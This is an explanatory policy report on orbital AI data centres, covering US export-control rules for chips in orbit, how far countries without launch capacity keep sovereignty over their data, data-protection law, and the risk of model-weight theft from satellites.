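Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, launching "a spacecraft, launch vehicle, payload, or other item into space" is not an export, a re-export (a shipment from one foreign country to another) or a transfer (a change of use or user within one foreign country). The State Department applies the same exemption to military equipment under eCFR's *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*.

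BIS could not remove the exemption on its own, because Congress has also written it into law. Under section 50919(f) of Title 51 of the US Code, launching a payload does not make it an export. The published text of § 734.18 dates from January 2025. BIS amended other provisions in the same part of its regulations in November 2026, but mentioned no change to the launch exemption in its summary of those amendments.

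Selling a satellite can be an export even if it stays in orbit. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, a person in the United States exports a spacecraft by transferring its registration, control or ownership to a person in, or a national of, a country under a US arms embargo. If the spacecraft services, assembles or supplies other spacecraft, a transfer to any foreign country counts as an export. Selling an ordinary data centre satellite to a company in an allied country is therefore not an export. A parallel rule covers resales by owners outside the United States.

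### The remote access rule

Until November 2026 a data centre in Malaysia could import Nvidia chips and rent them to a Chinese developer that was not allowed to buy them. BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule considerably narrows that position but keeps part of it.

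The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to have a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing power to a Chinese company, directly or through an intermediary. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by avoiding questions. BIS decides on applications case by case, and exempts the commercial recommender systems that online shops and social networks use.

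Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million. Computing power counts towards it whether it comes from one data centre or from several "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data so that they work as a unit, including over digital links. An operator therefore cannot avoid the rule by splitting a Chinese customer's work among linked sites. The firm advises operators to consider whether to separate Chinese customers' computing from everyone else's.

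The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. If a foreign data centre starts supplying Chinese companies above the threshold, the party making that change needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. A data centre that was already doing so before the rule appeared has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Foreign-made equipment is usually exempt from US controls if its American content is small enough, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption does not apply here. A European satellite builder therefore could not avoid the rule by limiting the American content of its spacecraft to a few chips.

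BIS also imposed a separate licence requirement on exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. At the same time, BIS formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, but BIS had never enforced it. The withdrawal makes it easier to launch chips from allied countries.

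### How many satellites would reach the threshold

Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s. In the table, the figures for SpaceX's AI1 assume that its computer performs as well as Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack does on the ground. Nvidia lists a higher speed for the rack in inference than in training. The table includes China's Chenguang-1 only for scale.

| Satellite | Operations per second | TPP | Share of the threshold |
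|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud-1 (one H100) | 989 trillion, 16-bit | 15,800 | 0.1% |
| Chenguang-1 | 25 quadrillion, 4-bit | 100,000 | 0.8% |
| AI1, at the training speed | about 2,520 quadrillion, 4-bit | 10.1 million | 84% |
| AI1, at the inference speed | about 3,600 quadrillion, 4-bit | 14.4 million | 120% |

No American satellite in orbit comes near the threshold, but one or two AI1 satellites would reach it. Lasers would join the Starmind satellites into a single network, so the satellites would probably count as linked data centres if the rule applied to them at all.

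TPP measures speed, so the TPP threshold limits how much computing power a customer can use at once, not how much computing it can do in total. A Chinese developer that rented slightly less than the equivalent of 760 H100s and ran them at 40 per cent of their maximum speed would perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about 13 months. Training a frontier model takes far more operations, so the TPP threshold would stop a Chinese company from training one in a reasonable time, but not from training a smaller model.

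### Whether the rule reaches satellites

BIS applies the rule to data centres "wherever located", which could include those in orbit. Covering them would also fit the rule's purpose, because BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from remotely using chips they cannot import, and orbital data centres can only be used remotely.

Export controls are hard to apply to chips in orbit because a company needs a licence only to export or re-export chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, and launching them is none of these. If a satellite operator later takes on a Chinese customer, the chips do not move from one country to another. The change of user also does not take place within a foreign country, since no state owns any part of outer space. The result would be the same if the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated a US-registered satellite as part of the United States, because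 the chips would not have left the country.

Other descriptions of the rule support this narrower reading. In its summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the new restrictions as applying to exports to "overseas data centers". In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS gives the aim as preventing evasion through data centres in third countries. A data centre in Texas that rents chips to a Chinese company also appears to fall outside the rule, because nobody exports its chips.

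The rule therefore probably covers a satellite if its chips left the United States before launch, and probably does not if it was launched from the United States. BIS could settle this in the final version and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, months before SpaceX plans to launch its first AI1 satellite.

### Five cases

The table shows how these rules apply to chips that a company launches, sells or rents, and to Chinese satellites.

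| Situation | Main rule | Who needs a US export licence |
|---|---|---|
| US owner launches its chips from Florida | Launch exemption | Nobody |
| US owner ships the chips to a foreign launch site | Chip and spacecraft controls | The exporter, depending on the country |
| US owner sells the satellite in orbit to an allied company | Spacecraft transfer rule | Nobody, unless the satellite services or assembles others |
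| US owner sells it in orbit to a Chinese company | Spacecraft transfer rule | The seller |
| US operator rents computing time to a Chinese AI developer | Remote access rule, if it applies | Probably nobody, if the chips left from US soil |
| Chinese operator launches smuggled chips | Chip controls | Whoever exported or re-exported the chips to China |
| Chinese operator launches domestic chips | Usually none | Usually nobody |

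#### Launch from Florida

SpaceX can move chips from a factory in Texas to a launch pad in Florida and put them in orbit without an export licence. It may still need a licence to share controlled technical data with a foreign engineer or customer, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats that as an export even when it happens inside the United States.

The rules are less clear if a Chinese company's American subsidiary buys chips in the United States and launches them in its own satellite. Delivering the chips within the country is not normally an export, and neither is the launch. However, the Federal Aviation Administration could stop the launch, because it can block launches that would jeopardise national security or foreign policy.

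#### A foreign launch site

Sending the same chips to a launch site abroad is an export, and the licence requirements depend on where the site is. An American company generally needs no chip licence for New Zealand or French Guiana. Brazil, which has a launch site at Alcântara, is one of the five countries on BIS's new list, though an American company could use the exemption for companies headquartered in the US. Sending chips to the Baikonur launch site in Kazakhstan requires a licence. A 2013 law forbids launching American satellites from China unless the president grants a waiver.

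Finished satellites come under separate spacecraft controls. Exporters can send most of them to close allies under a licence exception if they meet its conditions.

It is uncertain which country counts as the destination. Under § 734.13, goods that pass through one country on their way to another count as exports to the second. Orbit is not on BIS's list of countries, so a cautious exporter would treat the country with the launch site as the destination.

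The launch site also affects how the remote access rule applies. If an American company planned to rent the satellite to a Chinese developer above the threshold, it would need a licence to send the chips to New Zealand, but apparently not to launch them from Florida. The customer would get the same computing power in both cases, so the difference has little to do with national security.

#### A sale in orbit

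An American company could sell an ordinary data centre satellite in orbit to a British or Japanese company without an export licence for the satellite, but the seller might need a licence for the software and technical data that the buyer uses to operate it.

Large modular data centres could face stricter treatment. Selling a spacecraft to any foreign buyer is an export if the spacecraft helps to assemble or service others, as parts of Starcloud's proposed docked structure might. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2024) removed the licence requirement for exporting such spacecraft to Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. This was part of a wider revision in October 2024, which Akin Gump's *First Significant Changes in Over a Decade to US Export Controls* describes as the first major change to US space export controls in over a decade.

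If the buyer were Chinese, the American seller would need a licence even though the satellite did not move. BIS would almost certainly refuse, because the 2013 law also bans satellite exports to China without a presidential waiver. If a British company had bought the satellite first and wanted to resell it to a Chinese company, the resale would be a re-export, and the British company would need the licence.

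The two sets of controls identify a Chinese buyer differently. Chip controls depend on where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, while the spacecraft rule depends on whether the buyer is in an embargoed country or is a national of one. A Singaporean company with a Chinese parent clearly counts as Chinese for a shipment of chips, but it might not for the sale of a spacecraft in orbit. It is also unclear how the rules apply if an American company sells only the onboard computer and keeps the spacecraft, since § 734.13 covers transfers of spacecraft.

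#### Computing time for a Chinese developer

An American operator that rents out computing time keeps control of the satellite. If the remote access rule does not apply, the older view that computing capacity is not subject to BIS's regulations probably still applies. The operator could then rent any number of GPUs to a Chinese AI company without an export licence.

There are two important exceptions. First, Americans need a licence to support military intelligence work or weapons of mass destruction programmes in China. BIS warned in May 2025 that such support can include giving a customer access to chips for training AI models for those purposes. An operator would often find it hard to tell whether a commercial model was also meant for the military.

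Second, the rental might amount to a transfer of control. If a Chinese customer rented an entire satellite for its full five years and could command it, BIS could argue that the operator had exported the satellite. That argument would be much weaker if the customer could only submit computing jobs. Contracts in between, such as one that lets the customer install its own system software, would be the hardest to classify.

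#### Chinese satellites

If a Chinese satellite carries smuggled Nvidia chips, the offence took place when somebody sent the chips to China without a licence. The launch does not violate the export rules again, but US law forbids anyone to use, service or finance goods they know were exported illegally. American authorities can prosecute smugglers and put companies on the Entity List, whose members cannot receive American goods without a licence. They cannot recover the chips from orbit, and they would have little chance of recovering them from a data centre in China.

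Smugglers could easily supply enough chips for China's current orbital projects. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. About a thousandth of that amount would match the computing power planned for the completed Three-Body constellation. But the chips are probably more valuable on the ground, where one operator can join thousands of them in a single cluster.

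A Chinese company could also launch chips it had bought legally under the January 2026 policy. Since a launch is not a re-export, the United States could object only if the company broke the licence conditions.

Chinese chips usually need no American licence, except those whose makers used American technology illegally. In May 2025 BIS warned that Huawei's Ascend chips might be among these, so companies that used them could be breaking US law. This risk matters little to an operator in China, but a foreign buyer of Chinese computing satellites, such as Oman Lens, would have reason to ask which chips they contain.

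### Bills before Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would deal most directly with orbital computing because it would let BIS regulate remote access, not only the shipment of chips to a data centre. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the existing definition of an export predates the modern internet and was designed for physical shipments. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate.

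BIS could use this power over satellites without treating the launch as an export, so the exemption in Title 51 would not block it. American chips remain subject to BIS's regulations wherever they are, and the United States keeps jurisdiction over the satellites it registers. BIS would still have to decide which customers and uses to restrict. The act would also let BIS regulate data centres in Texas, so the agency could apply the same rules on the ground and in orbit.

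The Chip Security Act, introduced in both chambers of Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they are exported, re-exported or transferred. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been tampered with or was somewhere other than its licensed location. As introduced, the bill would not clearly apply to chips launched into orbit from Florida, because their owner would not have exported them.

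Nanos and colleagues also expect progress on the MATCH Act, which aims to align allied countries' controls on chipmaking machines with American ones. The act would affect Chinese orbital data centres indirectly, by making it harder for China to produce the chips those centres need.

### Verifying where a chip is

A chip can show roughly where it is by replying to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply takes. The signal can't travel faster than light, which covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip over fibre takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. Servers in different places can narrow down the location further.

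A location test could show that a chip licensed for Malaysia had not gone to China. A list of permitted countries would be useless for a chip in orbit, since a satellite in a near-polar orbit regularly passes over China and almost every other country. The test would instead have to show that the chip was on the right satellite.

Ground stations could be well suited to checking that a chip is in orbit by timing its replies. A radio signal takes about 4 milliseconds to reach a satellite 600 km overhead and return, and the chip needs a little longer to sign its answer. Over a day, stations in Texas and Australia could both get replies this fast from the same satellite, but a chip hidden on the ground could not be close enough to both. Checks sent through a laser relay network would be less precise because the route adds delay.

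Testing a satellite's chips from the ground would mainly be useful for confirming that they had been launched. An operator could declare 72 GPUs for a satellite, install 60 and send the other 12 to China. A test shortly after launch would find 12 chips missing. A later test would be less reliable, because a chip that seemed to be missing might have failed.

Location tests cannot show who is using a chip, so they would give an inspector little evidence of whether an orbital data centre's customer is in Houston or Shanghai. The operator would have to identify its customers, including those that rent through a reseller or shell company, and keep records that BIS could examine.

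### A gap in the controls or a tighter hold on the chips

The strongest argument that orbit opens a gap in export controls is a series of steps that might all be legal without an export licence. An American company launches satellites carrying AI chips from Florida, which is not an export. It sells them in orbit to a company in an allied country, which is not an export either, and the buyer rents them to a Chinese AI developer. If the chips were used on the ground, the buyer would have to import them, and the American company would need a licence if it knew about the Chinese customer.

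The companies could not plan this openly, because US law also forbids transactions meant to evade export controls. A buyer that found its Chinese customer years later would be much harder to prosecute. The sale would be public, because the FCC would have to approve the transfer of the radio licence, but the FCC does not decide who may rent the computers.

Direct rental by SpaceX would create less of a new gap in export controls, because a Chinese company can apparently already rent chips in an American data centre without an export licence. Orbital data centres would only add to the supply of chips available to rent.

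The strongest argument that orbit would tighten the controls is that putting more American chips there would leave fewer for smugglers to take to China. The 1.5 gigawatts that Nanos and colleagues found would fill 12,500 AI1 satellites. A smuggler can repack a server in a warehouse, relabel it and send it across several borders, but can't do that with a satellite. The United States would also know who owns each satellite and could order an American operator to cut off a customer.

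For American satellites, the second case is stronger at present. Physical smuggling already happens on a large scale, whereas no significant computing power in orbit falls within the legal gap. China could still launch its own chips or ones already smuggled into the country. The balance could change if SpaceX built thousands of satellites and sold some to foreign companies.

BIS could act before then. The exemption in Title 51 prevents it from treating the launch as an export, but it already treats some sales in orbit as exports. It could extend that rule to any satellite that exceeds the computing threshold and whose buyer has a Chinese parent or plans to serve Chinese customers. A rule for rentals would be easier to challenge in court, because a judge might find that selling computing time does not transfer an item. The Remote Access Security Act would remove most of that doubt.

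## What orbital computing means for countries that cannot launch it themselves

A country that rents computing power on a foreign satellite has less control over it than over a foreign company's data centre on its own soil. Its government can inspect a building, cut off the electricity or seize the site, but it can do none of this to a foreign satellite. The country would regain much of that control by buying a satellite and registering it at home, but it would still need foreign rockets to replace the satellite about every five years, and usually a foreign network to communicate with it. Nearly every state is in this position. Europe, India and Japan have rockets, but none that could launch data centres cheaply.

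### Three meanings of sovereignty

Governments use the phrase "digital sovereignty" for several aims. The European Space Policy Institute's *Data Centres in Space* (2025) describes the EU's version as control over data, operations and the underlying technology. A government may want its own law to govern the data, or the company that runs the computers to answer to its courts and regulators. It may also want assurance that nobody abroad can switch the service off.

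A service can pass one of these tests and fail another. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and cloud tools for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds a large stake, after the EU sanctioned Nayara. Indian law still applied to the refiner's data, but that did not keep the service running. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored access within days. Microsoft had good reason to avoid a court fight in India because it has a large business there.

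### How often foreign companies run local data centres

Many governments have tried to gain control of computing power by having data centres built at home. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* tests how well this works by looking at who operates them. In 2024 its researchers used an AI search tool to look for data centre projects in 193 countries, then checked the original articles and announcements by hand. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. They counted a company as the operator if it ran the site or provided the cloud service, and used investment as a rough measure of computing power.

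| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including inside China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic (other countries) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The paper concludes that foreign companies operate sites representing about 53 per cent of the investment. This figure includes Chinese companies' sites in China, which account for about 4 percentage points. Without them, the foreign share is 49 per cent. Even if every unknown operator turned out to be local, foreign companies would still account for about half of the investment.

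The data ends in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent boom, and has little on China because Chinese projects publish so little. It is still good evidence that having a data centre on its territory does not guarantee a country control over it. Having a domestic operator does not guarantee control either, because every AI project with known GPUs used American designs and so depends on US export policy each time it needs new chips.

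The researchers also estimate that the US government could claim jurisdiction over 76 per cent of the world's computing power. About 54 per cent is inside the United States, and American companies operate 48 per cent of the rest, which adds another 22 per cent of the world total. The result is approximate because the 54 per cent comes from a count of hyperscale data centres, the very large sites of the biggest cloud companies. If American companies put large amounts of computing into orbit, the US share would rise.

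### What a host country loses when the building is in orbit

A country that hosts a foreign-run data centre has some bargaining power, because an operator that cut the country off would risk losing the building and everything in it. Seizing the site might not keep the service going, however, since the operator could withdraw its software from abroad. A satellite operator would risk much less by cutting a country off, because its satellite passes over dozens of other countries every day and it can sell the same computing time to them.

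The table compares four arrangements. The last column assumes that the country's own company operates the satellite.

| What the state wants | Local building, local operator | Local building, US operator | Rented time on a US satellite | Own satellite, foreign launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its law governs the data | Yes | Yes, but US law applies too | Partly; US law covers the satellite and the operator | Yes, if it is the state of registry |
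| The operator answers to it | Yes | For its local business | Only through local customers, assets and ground stations | Yes |
| Nobody abroad can switch it off | Mostly, until it needs new chips | No | No | Mostly, until it needs a replacement or a foreign relay |

A relay is needed because satellites in the dawn-dusk orbit pass over the tropics only around six in the morning and six in the evening. At an altitude of 600 km, a ground station can reach a satellite up to about 1,750 km away, if the satellite has to be at least ten degrees above the horizon. A country near the equator would therefore have direct contact for about two hours around dawn and two around dusk, however many satellites shared the orbit. At midday its requests would have to go through relay satellites or a ground station in another country. Four hours of contact a day is enough to back up files, but not to run a service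 that people use all day.

A country could choose a different orbit and accept more time in the Earth's shadow, but it would then need dozens of satellites to keep one in view at all times. Most countries' own satellites would therefore still depend on Starlink or another foreign network.

### European and American law over the same data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to many companies outside Europe, and moving their computers into orbit changes little. In *Will In-Space Data Centers Take Privacy Laws Beyond Earth?*, Giannoni-Crystal (2026) describes four ways the GDPR could cover an orbital data centre. The operator might have an establishment in the EU, which can be as little as a small office. It might offer services to people there, for example by advertising in their languages or taking payment in euros. It might monitor their behaviour. Finally, the satellite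 might be registered in an EU member state, which Giannoni-Crystal compares to a ship sailing under that state's flag. European courts have not ruled on this last argument.

The first three depend on people and business activity, so any country could write a similar law. New York already requires companies to report breaches of its residents' private data, wherever they store it.

Enforcement is harder. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the suspension of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot whose maker had no office in the EU and would not cooperate. The app disappeared from app stores, but the website stayed online. Giannoni-Crystal expects that for now some authority will be able to reach each orbital operator on the ground, but that authority may not belong to the country whose residents need protection.

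It is less clear how the GDPR's limits on sending personal data to "third countries" would apply, because orbit is not a country. *What if AI data centres were put in space?* (Vale, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, lists these limits among the rules that may need clarification. European regulators look mainly at where the recipient is. A hospital in Lyon that gave patient records to an American satellite operator would therefore probably be transferring them to the United States. If the hospital used its own satellite, there would probably be no transfer, because no one else would receive the records.

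American law can put the operator in conflict with European law, because the CLOUD Act also covers data stored abroad. Article 48 of the GDPR allows European authorities to recognise a foreign order to disclose personal data only if it rests on an international agreement. ESPI notes that the EU and the United States have no agreement covering such orders. A European customer would face this conflict whether the American operator's computers were on the ground or in orbit.

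Customers can protect stored data by encrypting it and keeping the key, so the operator has nothing readable to hand over. This works less well for AI, because a model normally needs unencrypted data. Some chips can keep data encrypted everywhere except inside the processor, but the customer must then trust the chip's designer, which is usually American.

### Laws that require data to stay in the country

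Data localisation laws require companies to keep certain data inside a country. Read literally, these laws would rule out storing that data on any satellite, including the country's own, because orbit is not part of any state's territory.

The Reserve Bank of India requires companies to store payment data only in India. They may process it abroad if they bring it back and delete the foreign copy within a day. Under the same conditions, a bank could probably use an orbital data centre to check transactions for fraud, but it could not keep its payment records there.

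A government could amend its law to treat satellites on its register as part of its territory for this purpose. Vale reports that some companies and experts want regulators to consider a similar idea, a "digital flag state". States have long applied their laws to ships and aircraft in this way, but not consistently to satellites. The jurisdiction rules in the recent UN Convention against Cybercrime, for instance, mention ships and aircraft but not satellites.

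Companies that sell orbital storage tend to exaggerate how strict the laws on storing data abroad are. Chris Stott, executive chairman of the Florida start-up Lonestar Data Holdings, says in Via Satellite's *Are Orbital Data Centers the Next Frontier of AI Infrastructure?* (2026) that sending data out of the United States for storage is a federal crime, and that 141 countries have similar laws. But American companies store data abroad every day, and a Justice Department rule that restricts bulk transfers of sensitive data applies only to China and five other countries. The figure of 141 is close to common counts of countries with any data protection law, and most of those laws allow data to leave under certain conditions.

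### Lonestar's vault for governments

Lonestar wants to store governments' most important data in orbit. It has flown four test missions, two to the International Space Station and two to the Moon. It scheduled its first StarVault satellite for October 2026 and has already signed up government customers. Its president, Stephen Eisele, argues that storage suits orbit because it uses less than 15 per cent of a data centre's power. The company can also spread the data over many satellites.

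Eisele also says that a country's data in such a vault would be "out of reach of everyone" and still under that country's jurisdiction. Jurisdiction depends on which state registers the satellite. A satellite has only one state of registry, so if several governments share a satellite, at most one of them can have jurisdiction over it. The others have a contract with a Florida company, which is subject to the CLOUD Act. To get what Eisele describes, a government would need to acquire its own satellite, register it and hold the encryption keys.

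Brandon Karpf, who works on security partnerships at the Japanese telecoms company NTT, starts out more sceptical but reaches a similar view. Karpf examined five business models for orbital computing and considers only one viable, a "sovereign cloud" for customers who want to keep foreign authorities away from their data. These customers pay the highest price per unit of computing, so the service need not match the cost of ordinary data centres.

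They can also get much of this protection on the ground. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps copies of important state databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, where the servers have legal protection similar to an embassy's. Estonia has to trust Luxembourg, but Estonian staff can visit the servers and replace broken parts. A satellite makes more sense for a government that fears invasion and has no ally it trusts to host its data.

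### Europe's studies and small projects

Europe has studied orbital data centres for longer than most, but has spent little on them. The EU paid about €2 million for ASCEND, a 16-month feasibility study that began in 2023. CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists digital sovereignty and lower carbon emissions among the study's aims. Thales Alenia Space, a French-Italian satellite maker, led the work with partners including Airbus, ArianeGroup and Orange.

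Thales Alenia Space (2024) announced that orbital data centres were feasible and could return several billion euros by 2050. The plan was to have one gigawatt in orbit before 2050, about 4 per cent of the 23 gigawatts it expected the data centre market to reach by 2030. To reduce emissions significantly, the project would need a rocket with a tenth of the life-cycle emissions of existing ones, and no such rocket exists. The result also needs independent confirmation, because several of the partners would be paid to build the rocket or the data centre.

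ESPI calls European capacity in orbit "essential" for sovereignty, citing the conflict between the GDPR and the CLOUD Act. That conflict is a good reason to use a European operator, but not to put the computers in space. A European company with a data centre in Finland would be just as independent of American courts, and could open it much sooner.

ESPI's own cost model, from the Technical University of Munich, also shows that the project is a long way off. A gigawatt of capacity spread over 6,700 small satellites would cost twice as much to build as a data centre on the ground and more than three times as much to run. A design with 96 large units of 10 megawatts each could compete with expensive ground sites, but only if launch prices fall considerably and the computers last at least three years. ESPI describes assembly in orbit, which very large structures would need, as underdeveloped.

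Launch is Europe's biggest weakness. ESPI quotes a price of €3,700 to €4,700 per kilogram for Ariane 6, Europe's main rocket. At Forethought's figure of 41 kg per kilowatt, launching one gigawatt would cost €150 billion to €190 billion. According to Vale, the European Space Agency (ESA) hopes a future heavy rocket will cut the price to €280 per kilogram, which would reduce the total to about €11.5 billion. Until then, a large European fleet would have to launch with SpaceX, whose launches need American licences.

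The EU's plans have become more modest. At a workshop in Brussels in May 2026, speakers said that full deployment was at least decades away and that Europe should start with small demonstrations, according to EU Space's *Orbital Data Centres workshop looks into the prospects of sovereign computing*. Some are under way. ESA's Φ-sat-2 satellite uses AI to process its own pictures, and in March 2026 the Luxembourg start-up Edge Aerospace tested a small computer in orbit, using a SpaceX rocket to launch it.

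*China's lead in orbital data centres risks leaving Europe behind* (Lahiri, 2026) reports an August warning from ESPI that Europe might end up relying on others to process its own satellite data. This is a more immediate concern than large AI models. Europe already has the satellites that collect the data and can afford to put modest computers on them.

### The proposed EU Space Act

The EU could also use access to its market to gain some control over foreign operators. The European Commission sent its proposed Space Act to the member states in June 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Regulation on the safety, resilience and sustainability of space activities* (2026). Hogan Lovells explains that some of the Act's duties would apply to operators outside the EU that supply space-based data or services to customers inside it.

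Cyprus, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2026, proposed a revised text in March. According to E+H's *From Satellites to Data*, it was meant to stop operators from avoiding the rules by moving to another country and selling the same data from there. But Oh Lam (2026), in *Space-Based Data Providers in the EU and U.S*, says the definition of a "space-based data provider" is circular and matches no existing category in EU law.

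The definition of space-based data matters a great deal for orbital data centres. A photograph taken by a satellite clearly qualifies, but if somebody in Lyon types a question and a model in orbit answers it, the data came from the ground and only the processing took place in space. Vale suggests extending the Act's definitions to make such cases clearer.

Foreign operators could enter the EU market more easily if the EU judged their home country's rules equivalent to its own. In November 2026 the European Parliament's industry committee voted 72 to 1 to limit such decisions to four years, renewable for one more, and to require equal access for European companies in return, as The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU 'Space Act' as orbital congestion doubles in three years* (2026) reports. SpaceX would then have a reason to satisfy European regulators. But the EU's main sanction would be to shut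 a service out of its market, which does not help a country that fears losing that service.

The proposed EU Space Act may be years away. In May 2026, every member state still had formal reservations, and the treatment of foreign operators was among the unresolved questions, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)* (2026). SatNews' *EU Governments Reject Third Rewrite of Proposed EU Space Act* (2026) reports that the governments have since rejected a third rewrite.

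### India, Japan and the Gulf

Projects elsewhere are also small. The Indian start-up TakeMe2Space tested a computer in orbit on the upper stage of an Indian rocket launched in December 2024. It lost its first full satellite, MOI-1, when another Indian rocket failed in January 2026. India has its own launch industry, so it depends less on foreign companies than most countries do, but its rockets are too small and expensive to launch a large fleet of satellites.

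In Japan, NTT and the satellite operator SKY Perfect JSAT founded the joint venture Space Compass in 2022, with capital of 18 billion yen. They planned to relay satellite data by laser first and add computing in orbit later. That order makes sense for a country that wants independence, because a computing satellite is of limited use without a relay network.

Oman Lens has gone furthest in the Gulf by ordering 20 satellites from STAR.VISION. Oman Lens will own the satellites, and Oman may be able to register them if it counts as having procured the launch. Oman would still rely on China for software updates and probably for replacements.

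### China's offer of shared access

Chinese companies present orbital computing as something other countries could share. Liu Yaoqi, head of the Beijing company Comospace and a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, says in Global Times' *Space-based computing could help equalize global access to computing power* (2026) that satellites could bring AI services to remote schools, clinics and farms. Liu promises open interfaces, technical standards and development tools so others can write programs for the satellites without building satellites themselves, but adds that openness does not mean giving technology away.

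Open standards would let a country move its programs to another supplier if relations with China worsened. But the offer would give the country only access to computing, with no say over the satellites. The operator would remain a Chinese company under Chinese law, which can require companies to hand over data they hold abroad. Global Times is a state newspaper, and Liu sells this technology. The offer includes no prices, guarantees or named partner countries.

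### Access for poorer countries

The Space Review's *Space race or space divide* argues that orbital data centres would make poorer countries more dependent. A few companies would own the satellites and a few governments would regulate them, while everybody else could only buy computing time. Its best evidence comes from the conflict between Iran and the United States, when pressure from the US government led commercial satellite operators to stop selling images of the region. A government could put the same pressure on a company that rents out computers in orbit.

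A customer can replace lost computing more easily than lost satellite images, as long as data centres on the ground have spare capacity. A country could limit the damage from being cut off by keeping its data and a copy of the AI model at home, and by signing contracts with both American and Chinese suppliers. It would then lose speed and capacity in a crisis, but not all of its computing. The risk is greater if computing in orbit becomes much cheaper than on the ground and local data centres close.

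Low orbit is also filling up, according to the article. The number of tracked objects there rose by 76 per cent between 2019 and 2025, to more than 24,000. In six months, Starlink satellites made 145,000 manoeuvres to avoid collisions, about 800 a day. Countries that launch their first satellites later will have to spend more on avoiding collisions. However, their weather and farming satellites do not need constant sunlight, so they can use less crowded orbits.

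The Space Review calls for a moratorium on large orbital data centres until states agree on international rules. It argues that companies are using a shared resource without most countries' consent. The Outer Space Treaty calls the use of space "the province of all mankind", but it lets every state use space freely and gives none a veto. A moratorium would need the agreement of the United States and China, which have the most to lose from it.

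Liu replies that orbital data centres could serve places that cables and data centres on the ground do not, but this is only partly convincing. To use an AI model, a village clinic needs a satellite terminal, a laptop and perhaps a hundred watts from a solar panel. Starlink can already connect that clinic to a data centre in Mumbai or Virginia. Moving the model into orbit would not make the terminal or the subscription cheaper.

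Orbital computing could be more useful to a government that wants its own computing power but has an unreliable grid, though for now a sunny country in that position would do better to build on the ground. Of the 775 projects in the study, 12 per cent ran into serious trouble, and shortages of energy, money, skilled staff or chips were among the main causes. In Pakistan the figure was 30 per cent. A satellite has its own power supply, but a ground site can also generate its own power with a solar farm and batteries. By Forethought's figures, such a site would cost less than orbit even if launch prices fell to $250 per kilogram.

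If launches become cheap, countries could also buy satellites together. Intelsat, founded in 1964, let governments own shares in a common fleet of communications satellites even if they had no rockets. The American member, Comsat, held about 61 per cent at first, but its share fell as other countries joined and used the satellites more.

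## How orbital data centres can be robbed, attacked and defended

A thief may copy the AI models that an orbital data centre runs, and an enemy may stop it working. Forethought concludes that orbit makes theft substantially harder and destruction easier. But a thief can usually target a copy of the model on the ground instead, and a large fleet of small satellites would be expensive to shoot down.

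### Which routes to a model orbit closes

A thief mainly wants a model's weights, the parameters that the developer sets in training. Whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions and without paying for the training. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels (SL) by the attackers that a system could probably stop:

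- SL1 stops amateurs.
- SL2 stops professionals who make moderate or untargeted attempts.
- SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4 stops most standard operations by leading state agencies.
- SL5 stops most of the operations to which the most capable states give top priority. RAND considered it out of reach in 2024.

RAND sorts the 38 methods into nine categories. The last column of the table applies them to a satellite that nobody visits after launch.

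| RAND's category | Example | Effect of moving to orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Breaking in, or plugging in a malicious device | Almost impossible after launch |
| Human intelligence | Bribing or blackmailing an employee | No staff on site, but engineers on the ground remain |
| Access to isolated data or networks | Eavesdropping, or reading a chip's stray radio emissions | Harder to get near the chips, but data has to travel over long links |
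| Supply chain | Tampering with a component | Same risk before launch, and no inspection afterwards |
| Unauthorised code | Exploiting a software flaw | None |
| Stolen credentials | Tricking someone into revealing a password | None |
| Flaws in access control | A backdoor in the login system | None |
| Bypassing security altogether | Finding a less secure copy of the weights | None |
| Attacks specific to AI | Imitating a model by studying its answers | None |

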